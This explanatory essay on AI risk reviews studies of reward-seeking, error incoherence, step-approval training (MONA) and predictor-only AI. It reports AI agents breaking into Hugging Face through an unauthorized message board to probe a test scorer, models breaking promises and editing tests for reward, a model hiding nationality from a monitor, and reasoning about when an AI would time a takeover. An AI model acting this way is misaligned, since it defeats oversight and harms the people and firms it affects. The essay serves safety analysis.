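If Christiano is right, keeping tasks short does not guarantee safety. But deceptive alignment requires a system to understand that it is in training and what would happen if it did badly. A robot that knew only about wiring could not be deceptively aligned, no matter how many years it worked.

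### Are failures on long tasks random or purposeful?

A system that persistently pursued the wrong goal should often go wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether AI failures look like this. They gave models each task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. For software tasks, the researchers recorded a 1 for each automatic test that the model's code passed and a 0 for each one it failed. For a single test, the calculation works out like this:

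| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that fails every time is perfectly coherent on this measure, while one that fails occasionally is mostly incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also much more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain the result. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

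Larger models were not reliably more coherent. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, they learned where the lowest point was faster than they learned to move toward it steadily. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

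These results count against the idea that a long chain of reasoning by itself makes AI pursue a stable goal. They are weaker evidence against Soares, because his argument concerns systems that succeed at long tasks, and a model whose results vary more as tasks get longer has not yet learned to get back on course after something unexpected happens. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones can run a simulated business for a year without losing track of what they are doing.

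The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers saw little difference between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that where the two differ, consistent errors would become the main kind as models improve.

A high incoherence score also doesn't mean that an agent acted without purpose. The measure compares separate attempts and does not examine how the steps within one attempt fit together. Suppose an agent does a job honestly 29 times and carries out an elaborate fraud on the thirtieth. By the arithmetic in the table, about 97% of its error is incoherent, even if it planned the fraud from start to finish. In a quiz, averaging many answers would hide such an outlier, but averaging can't undo a fraud that has already emptied a company's bank account.

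### Learning to please the grader

Christiano did think that a system that gets high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

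Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. The other set reversed these preferences.

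Neither style is better, so if both copies adopt the style they predict the grader will like, the grader has more influence on the model than the users do. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might have recognized the test and changed its behavior. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but often failed for the model trained to please users.

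They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The influence of those three changed much less relative to one another.

A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

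| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A developer who tested honesty only under those conditions would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

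Rewarding a model for cheating strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by changing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

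This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to care about its grader's judgment, but it is less clear how far the finding extends. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly used short programming tasks, and worked with snapshots that lacked the safety training companies give models before release. They also had to adjust their method repeatedly before it worked reliably.

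A model can also seek a grader's approval without having a distant goal. If its only goal is a good score on an hour's work, its goal horizon is an hour, even if it has the same goal on every job. But a model might also seek approval to protect some other goal, as in Christiano's account of deceptive alignment. The method can't distinguish these two models, because both would do what they predicted the grader would reward.

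### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A forum post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to examine when training should produce reward-seeking and when it should produce separate skills that earn reward without the system thinking about reward. The model predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, a tendency to think about reward can become dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very weak.

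Suppose developers can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they divide them evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind can help in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can help in only ten. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so more variety favors that habit over narrower tricks.

This is a prediction from theory, and the o3 results don't test it, because that study followed one run over time and did not compare more and less varied training. Varied training also favors useful general skills, such as arithmetic and careful checking. But if the prediction is right, a company that trained one general model to do hundreds of jobs would create more pressure toward reward-seeking than one that trained a separate system for each job. That would be a reason to prefer specialized systems even where a general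 one was cheaper.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which many agents worked separately for up to several days. Some of them found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

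Much of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not complete within the rules. They were told to break into targets by one method only, and the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. Instead of giving up, many agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and treated Hugging Face as a possible source of information about how the scorer worked.

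METR had AI tools classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
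| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier records. Most of this effort was unnecessary. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

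This resembles the obstacle-removing behavior Soares described. The agents kept looking for ways past everything that blocked a passing score: an impossible task, a rule against other methods and another company's security. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, although one agent refused to take part and another stopped a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

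The incident also fits the finding that training can make models seek high scores from graders. But METR did not investigate how the behavior arose, so we can't conclude that reward-seeking caused the break-in. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

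The agents' goals do not seem to have been fixed in the way Christiano's critics fear. Hundreds of agents dropped their work within hours when a more promising project appeared on the message board. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to another agent with the same task, and that second agent then organized much of the later work. Each agent had limited time to work, but the project outlasted the agents that started it. A company that looked only for long-term goals inside individual agents could miss this kind of persistence.

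The agents in METR's report gained computing resources and access that their designers never meant them to have, which is power-seeking on a small scale. They did it within a few days and for a test score, and none of their reported motives involved power over people or plans for the distant future. Carlsmith's working assumption that dangerous goals extend more than a month ahead may therefore be too optimistic for fast agents working in large numbers, at least where the danger is a break-in rather than a takeover.

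METR's account has its own limits. The investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behavior.

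### Do all capable agents behave this way?

Skill at long tasks does not inevitably lead to such conduct. In Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra made the most money and did not lie. GPT-6 Sol, which came second, lied to its suppliers.

Models also differ in how often they cheat. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. That comparison doesn't show whether the models that cheated less were equally skilled.

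Astra's honesty is weak evidence for Byrnes's suggestion that other desires can restrain the drive to finish a task, because Astra may have done well enough without lying. Cheating also differs from power-seeking. An agent may edit a test to get a better score without wanting wider influence, and one that never cheats on tests could still seek influence when the stakes are higher. A model might also behave well because it believes someone is checking. The late snapshot of o3 kept its promises 91% of the time when it thought its grader rewarded honesty.

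Even a low rate of cheating would add up when companies use agents constantly. If each run had an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be about 63%. At 5%, it would be more than 99%.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of task length, so neither shows whether agents cheat more or persist in their goals more on longer tasks. A better test would give the same agent short and long versions of one job, cancel both halfway through, and record how often the agent stopped working on each.

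## Can long work be done by AI systems without long-range goals?

If companies could get long jobs done without any system needing a long-range goal, it would matter less whether training gives agents persistent goals. Researchers have proposed that companies divide a job into short, checked steps, train systems on approval of each step, or use systems that only make predictions. They have also proposed that governments limit systems that combine great ability with freedom to act.

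### A chief executive made of parts

Carlsmith describes how a company could automate its chief executive's long-term planning without building any system whose goal is the company's success. He credits the example to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Eric Drexler gave similar ones in 2019. At the hospital network considering a cancer center, one module would predict how a plan would affect earnings over the next 20 years. A second would write plans for which the first predicts high earnings. A third would predict whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would break the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

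None of these modules has or needs a goal beyond its current answer. But Carlsmith points out that together they plan strategically for long-term earnings, because the company designed them to. The system as a whole has a goal horizon of 20 years.

Such a system could still produce a plan for gaining power. Suppose the second module writes 10,000 plans, and one is to buy every ambulance company in the region so that rival hospitals depend on the network for patients. An accurate forecaster will give that plan a high score. The search will also favor plans that the forecaster overrates, because they score higher than equally good plans that it rates accurately.

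Dividing the planning among modules still makes it easier to supervise. The modules can exchange plans as text that people can read, and a real panel of judges could replace the third module. A forecaster trained only to answer the current question also has little reason to resist being switched off. However, Carlsmith notes that including a person makes a difference only if their work constrains what the whole system does. Software could replace judges who approve every plan within a minute.

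### Two hundred steps

Short steps also let people catch mistakes before they spread. Suppose opening the cancer center takes 200 steps, an AI system gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the project. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Now suppose somebody checks every step, catches nine errors in ten and has them fixed. Only one step in 1,000 then contains an uncorrected error, and the chance of success becomes

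0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

The system can achieve this without looking any further ahead, but the result depends heavily on the checker. If the checker is another AI system that has some of the same blind spots and catches only half the errors, the chance of success is 37%.

Checking all 200 steps at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours and catches 1.8 errors on average, or one for every 111 checks. A person who finds errors so rarely may stop looking carefully.

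### Why firms let AI keep going

A firm can save most of that time by checking less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. They call a run of adjacent AI steps with one human check at the end a *chain*. If the result fails the check, the AI repeats the chain until it succeeds. The expected human time is

time per check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

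where each q is the chance that the AI gets one step right. The number of steps affects human time only through the chance of failure, because the person looks only at the final output. Applied to the 200-step project, the formula gives these results:

| Steps between checks | Expected number of checks | Human time at 10 minutes per check | Steps the AI runs, including repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
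| 1 | 202 | 34 hours | 202 |
| 10 | 22 | 3.7 hours | 221 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 66 minutes | 331 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 55 minutes | 546 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 75 minutes | 1,493 |

Human time is lowest when someone checks the AI's work about every 100 steps. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the best interval for a longer job would be about 1,000 steps. Firms therefore have a reason to leave more reliable AI unsupervised for longer.

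Chaining can also make it worthwhile to automate a step that a person does better. Suppose a data scientist needs 30 minutes to check a report, and the AI gets the analysis and the report right 90% of the time, so the expected checking time is 33 minutes. The data scientist could find the data in five minutes, while checking the AI's data search separately would take ten. But if the AI adds the search to its chain and gets that right 90% of the time too, the expected checking time rises only to 37 minutes, so the firm saves about a minute by automating the search.

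Passing work between people also takes time. In one three-task example from Demirer and colleagues, the cheapest way to organize the work costs 9 units when hand-offs are free and 18 when they are not. A firm that puts a person in the middle of an AI chain may have to pay for both the check and the hand-off.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory by combining O*NET's tasks with data on how people use Claude. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to one another, and that AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighboring ones. This supports the theory, but the evidence depends on GPT having put each occupation's tasks in the right order. The model also implies that better AI may change little for a while and then lead a firm to reorganize all at once, which could remove several human checks at the same time.

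The table overstates the savings for a project like the cancer center. Judging the result of 100 steps usually takes longer than judging one, and the network can't build seven hospitals to get one that passes inspection. Frequent checks should therefore persist longest where a failed attempt is expensive.

AI systems could check one another instead, but the checkers need authority. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes a study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to penalize the cheats or stop the work. The researchers who ran the study think the cheating could have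 been contained if those agents had had such powers.

### Approving steps without waiting for results

Checks work best against errors visible in a single step. A harmful plan may consist of several steps that each look fine, and outcome-based training can teach a system to make such plans if they earn a high reward. *Process-based training* instead rewards a system for steps that an overseer judges sensible before seeing the results.

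Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a version of this developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds an overseer's approval, a₁:

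r₁ + a₁

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. In the battery project, the system could learn to propose experiments whose benefits come much later, but the chemists who approve them would supply the foresight. Training gives the system no incentive to set up a later reward that the chemists did not foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments:

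| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Write tests so easy that bad code passes | Write code that does better on separate, thorough tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the new text | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decide about as well as possible without knowing the nationality |
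| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two | Push in one |

The loan task shows how an overseer can miss a plan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did only 70% of the time. A monitor read the entire rewritten application and penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It then based its decision on that tone, which the monitor almost never flagged.

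MONA prevented this without a better monitor. In this task and the programming task, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first. With MONA, rewriting the application in a useful tone earned no reward, so the model did not learn to do it.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based their approval of the rewritten text on how well the copy did, and the hidden signals returned. Asking outside experts to predict the outcome could cause the same problem, because they might notice the signal and correctly predict a high score without mentioning how the system would get it.

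### What step approval gives up

In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would have had to see its value in advance. MONA can still exceed human ability, since people can recognize good plans they could not have made. But it gives up strategies that people can't understand, including good ones.

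According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), rewarding steps is sure to lead to the best outcome only if every action that earns the most reward over the whole process is also one of the best for the final result. If the chemists consistently prefer a familiar additive to an odd one that would make the battery last longer, a system trained on their approval will choose the familiar one, and more training will make it do so more reliably.

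MONA also can't stop cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each expected test and returned a stored answer. It could also try to mislead the overseer about the step. Developers therefore have to keep each step short enough that it can't do unacceptable harm. For a very capable system, that might mean stopping it every few seconds.

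Letting the system look a few steps ahead can improve its work, but it brings back some of the danger. In the camera task, a system with poor guidance from its overseer needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but lengthening the horizon also made it more likely to block the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. It reports that in the original study's published results, ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behavior 7.7% of the time. With perfect approval, MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then used approval from a program that had learned to recognize good and bad behavior. The best of these systems also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original,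 so its poor performance may mostly be due to too little training.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works in simple settings, but the language tasks had only two steps and the longer task took place on a small grid. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They advise closer monitoring first, because they think developers can probably still detect and correct cheating before it does catastrophic harm. Nobody has yet shown that step approval can train a system to manage a project lasting months, which a bottleneck task might require.

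### Prediction without a goal

A more radical option is to build a system that doesn't choose actions for their effects. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a battery will still work in 20 years, it would estimate the chance without trying to make the battery last.

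Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities are enough to design experiments. Suppose the battery team has two equally likely theories, that heat damages the electrolyte or that traces of water do. Dry cells in a hot room would have a 90% chance of failing under the heat theory and a 10% chance under the water theory. If they fail, the heat theory becomes 90% likely. If the chances of failure in a different experiment were 60% and 40%, a failure would make the heat theory only 60% likely. The system can compare these predictions to work out that the first experiment is more informative, and people can decide whether to run it.

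A prediction can still change the world, for example when an election forecast persuades people not to vote. To guard against this, the system could predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. Its developers would also keep its training separate from the real effects of its answers, so that it could not learn to cause the events it predicts.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for the system's safety. The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), calls a system honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the kinds of model it can learn, not on the effects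 those answers would have.

Training data need special treatment too, because people write many things that are false or self-serving. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), if a company calls its product safe, the system would record that the company said so on a certain date and treat whether the product is safe as a separate question.

The paper's arguments for accuracy and safety both assume that the trained system's probabilities come close to those an ideal reasoner would calculate from the same data, so both depend on how well training achieves this. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer, but that has to be shown for a system able to do advanced science.

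Even a pure question-answering system could have bad incentives. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system trained to minimize its future errors might benefit from making the world more predictable or steering users toward easy questions. LawZero's design directly addresses this problem, because training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers.

It is harder to control how people use the predictions. A company could ask which email is most likely to win a contract, have software send it automatically, and ask again after the reply. The predictor would have no goal, but the predictor and the software together would be an agent, much like the chief executive made of modules.

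Bengio's team also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for agents that other people build. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the guardrail would block the patch if that chance was too high. This restricts what the agent can do but doesn't change its goals. The limit on the chance of harm per action also has to reflect how often the agent acts. If a hospital allows actions with a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and its agents take 10,000 such actions a day, it should expect about one serious harm every day.

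### Will companies stop at prediction?

Genewein and colleagues accept that even superhuman ability does not strictly require agency, but they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents because human supervision is slow and expensive. Carlsmith similarly expects competition to push companies to automate their long-term aims more and more completely. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible".

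These forecasts about what companies will want don't show that long work needs a system with long-range goals. Competition also doesn't always favor removing checks. If the cancer center is worth $10 million, raising its chance of success from 13% to 82% is worth about $6.9 million. That is far more than 33 hours of somebody's time costs, so a rival that skipped the checks would usually lose.

The financial case for checking every step weakens as AI becomes more reliable. If the system got 99.999% of steps right, the project would succeed 99.8% of the time without any checks. Checking every step would then add less than 0.2 percentage points to the success rate, worth under $20,000, and the network might reasonably skip the checks to save time and avoid delay. But those checks may also have been a person's only chance to notice that the system was pursuing a plan of its own. A low error rate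 does not rule out such a plan, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal makes few visible mistakes. Companies may therefore remove human checks just as systems become capable enough to need checking for plans of their own.

### Limiting autonomy by law

No single company can fix this if its rivals gain by removing their checks. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced technology, calls for legal caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes strict liability for systems with all three, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

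Developers could reduce their liability by leaving out one of the three properties. The hospital network could still use a brilliant AI adviser with broad knowledge if people made the decisions and carried them out. If the liability rule applied to everyone, rivals would also gain less by letting their advisers act alone. The rule would slow the work wherever people could not keep up, and the law would keep people doing part of any bottleneck task that requires strategy.

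Aguirre's proposal is a policy argument without experimental results. One difficulty is that autonomy depends on both the model and how people use it, as with the predictor whose emails a company sends automatically. Computing power is easier to measure, but capping it would restrict a predictor like Scientist AI as much as an agent that used the same amount.

The rule would also have to apply in many countries, or developers could move to places without it. Genewein and colleagues call such international agreement "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target". Even within one country, regulators would have to decide what counts as human control, because a person who approves actions too quickly to judge them doesn't really control them.

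## Could the danger arrive before the last bottleneck is automated?

Even if companies can automate every bottleneck without strategic AI, a dangerous system could appear long before growth speeds up. Very fast growth requires machines that can do nearly every essential task, while a system may need only a few abilities to cause serious harm.

### One broken link

Charles Jones explains this difference with a chain of 20 links in an interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026). If machines make 17 of the links infinitely strong, the other three still limit the chain's strength. But someone who wants to ruin the chain only has to break one link. Jones concludes that the benefits of AI will take a long time to arrive, while "the bad can happen very quickly".

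Jones and Tonetti's production function shows how lopsided this is. Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks that each produce 1, and σ is 0.3:

| What changes | Effect on total output |
|---|---|
| One task becomes infinitely productive | +2% |
| Seventeen tasks become infinitely productive | +125% |
| One task loses half its output | −8% |
| One task loses 90% of its output | −65% |
| One task stops completely | −100% |

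Real economies are less fragile over short periods because firms keep inventories and people repair damage. If output fell by 65% for a week and then recovered, the loss would be about 1.25% of a year's output. The formula is a better guide to damage that nobody can quickly repair or work around. In slides from February 2026, Jones gives ASML's chipmaking machines as an example of a weak link.

In the interview, Jones imagines AI hacking the electricity grid or setting all the balances at a bank to zero, either by its own decision or on someone's orders. He thinks AI can already do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer, or will be able to in less than five years. He once found weak links reassuring because he assumed they would add 20 or 30 years before AI could build a dangerous virus, just as they delay the economic benefits. He now thinks that was a mistake, and is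 more worried than he was a year earlier.

An attack can have weak links too. Jones accepts that making a virus might take laboratory work and that most attempts would probably fail, but he points out that a terrorist could ask for a hundred designs. If each had an independent 3% chance of working, there would be a 95% chance that at least one worked. But the attempts would not be independent if the terrorist lacked the skill to make any of the designs. The same shortage of hands-on skill that slows growth would then slow the attack. The asymmetry is therefore most convincing for attacks that someone can carry out entirely by computer.

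### Which abilities bring power?

The abilities that Carlsmith links to real power, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy, mostly require only a computer or a conversation, though laboratory research is an exception. *Silicon leash*, a post on a personal blog, points out that a company can deploy a million AI agents in an afternoon but can't do the same with robots. It predicts that office work will be automated before factory work. An AI system could therefore outperform the best humans at hacking or persuasion while electricians and carers remained hard to replace.

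The danger could arrive before the last bottleneck is automated even if AI did not learn computer work first. Suppose growth requires 20 tasks, four of which bring power, and AI masters them in random order. On average, it would master the first of those four after about four tasks and the last after about 17. It would have an 80% chance of mastering all four before the last of the 20 tasks.

The difference between four tasks and 17 depends on whether one ability is enough. Hacking alone might be enough to cause a blackout. Taking and keeping control of a country would probably also require persuasion and strategy, and AI's progress across these abilities has been uneven. Agents broke into Hugging Face, but none of the 15 companies that AI ran for Andon Labs made a profit. The faster automation of AI research could narrow the gap between these abilities before it does much for the physical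 work that growth needs.

Ability alone also does not make a system misaligned. An excellent hacking program that stops when its task ends may be very dangerous in a criminal's hands, but it meets only one of Carlsmith's three conditions. An early AI takeover would require systems with these abilities to also have agentic planning, strategic awareness and a fairly long goal horizon, whether developers built these in or training produced them.

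### Would AI turn on the people who maintain it?

One might reply that an AI system has little to gain from attacking people while it still needs them to keep its computers running. Cotra (2026) proposes watching for the point at which this dependence ends in *Self-sufficient AI*. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep multiplying without human labor. She thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. *Silicon leash* predicts that even a superintelligent system would depend on human cooperation for its chips for at least a decade.

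This is a good argument that an AI system with long-term goals would avoid killing everyone before it had replacements, but a much weaker argument that it would avoid seizing power. Stalin could not have mined the Soviet Union's coal alone, but he ruled the people who did. An AI system with control of money, communications or weapons might likewise keep people working for it.

The restraint also works only on systems that look far enough ahead to account for their chips wearing out. Finding a takeover worthwhile also requires looking far ahead. A system whose only goal is a passing score by Friday has little reason to seize a country, but it also has little reason to protect the power supply it will need next year.

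A patient system might simply wait until robots can replace people. Suppose it expects a takeover to succeed 20% of the time today and 80% of the time once the robots are ready, but has a 10% chance each year of being replaced by a newer model. If the robots are ten years away, waiting gives it a

0.9¹⁰ × 80% ≈ 28%

chance of success, so it should wait. If they are 15 years away, the figure falls to 16%, and acting now is better, provided it values an early success as highly as a later one. Dependence on people would make an early success less valuable, but frequent replacement gives the system a reason to hurry. If it does wait, its good behavior in the meantime tells us little about what it will do once people are no longer necessary.

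AI may also come to depend on fewer skilled people before capable robots arrive. Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a possible intermediate step in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. That would speed up growth by easing the shortage of electricians. A strike by experienced electricians would also put less pressure on the people or AI giving the instructions.

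### Misuse does not wait for strategic AI

A person who misuses AI can supply the goal and the strategy. Jones compares this to giving everyone a red button. In his view, the world has avoided a major nuclear incident for decades partly because few parties have nuclear weapons. If eight billion people each had a button and a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, we should expect eight presses a year.

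Powerful AI models differ from such a button because developers build in safeguards and an attacker may still need equipment and skill, though Jones says that people can easily get around the safeguards in all current models. But misuse can begin as soon as one determined person has access to a capable model, while the economic benefits usually require millions of people and firms to change how they work.

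The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical. It distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products, individual users adopting them, and diffusion through society, which may require new laws and ways of organizing firms. Slow diffusion limits how many power stations a faulty AI system can control. But it does much less to stop a criminal, who can use AI to attack a power station that doesn't use AI.

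Jones also estimates how much it would be worth paying to avoid a catastrophe. American policy analysts often value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones notes that this calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, but he thinks it is easy to justify spending at least $100 billion on safety, about a third of 1% of American GDP. Weak links may delay AI's benefits much longer than its risks, so there is a case for spending that money well before AI has made the country much richer.

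### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of society without anyone attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. As AI takes over those roles, they argue, people lose both direct control and the indirect influence that comes from being needed.

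A government that collects most of its taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also can't ignore them entirely, because they can strike or refuse to serve as soldiers or officials. If robots and AI systems do all this work, the taxes come from whoever owns the machines, and people can no longer stop anything by striking. A government that keeps human officials on principle may fall behind one that replaces them. AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying, while AI-written news and entertainment could make the change seem natural. None of these systems would have to plan a takeover, and even robots that could only wire buildings and nurse patients would contribute to people's loss of influence.

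The weak-links model suggests that some of this influence would last until quite late, because spending shifts toward the essential tasks that people still do. Electricians would gain bargaining power as machines took over other work, and would lose it only when machines could wire buildings too. The greatest loss of economic influence would then come at about the same time as the greatest growth. But the electricians' bargaining power would not necessarily help accountants or translators. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, predicts that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents, so many could lose influence while people still hold most jobs.

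The main criticism is that this process would concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest that money for them, and governments could tax any wages that AI did earn. People with money would still decide which films, news and AI advisers to pay for. AI advisers would also warn the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies if they were about to lose control, unless the advisers were misaligned. The post's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

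An example shows how much income could shift between people. Suppose wages make up 60% of income, and the poorer nine-tenths of the population receive 70% of wages and 30% of capital income. Together they get 54% of all income. If wages disappear and nothing else changes, their share falls to 30%. They could still be better off if total output rose by more than 80%, but they would receive a smaller share of it and could no longer strike.

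The criticism is strong on income but weaker on control, because formal authority does not guarantee real influence. The British government acts in the king's name, but he makes few of its decisions. A rich shareholder who follows an AI adviser on every vote may also decide very little. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is well aligned, and that a slow process gives them time to notice problems and respond.

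Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People organize, strike, pass laws and refuse to use technologies. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of very powerful AI could likewise set off a serious social conflict before such AI exists. These reactions make a smooth decline into powerlessness less likely, but they add a danger that could arrive before AI has automated any important bottleneck.

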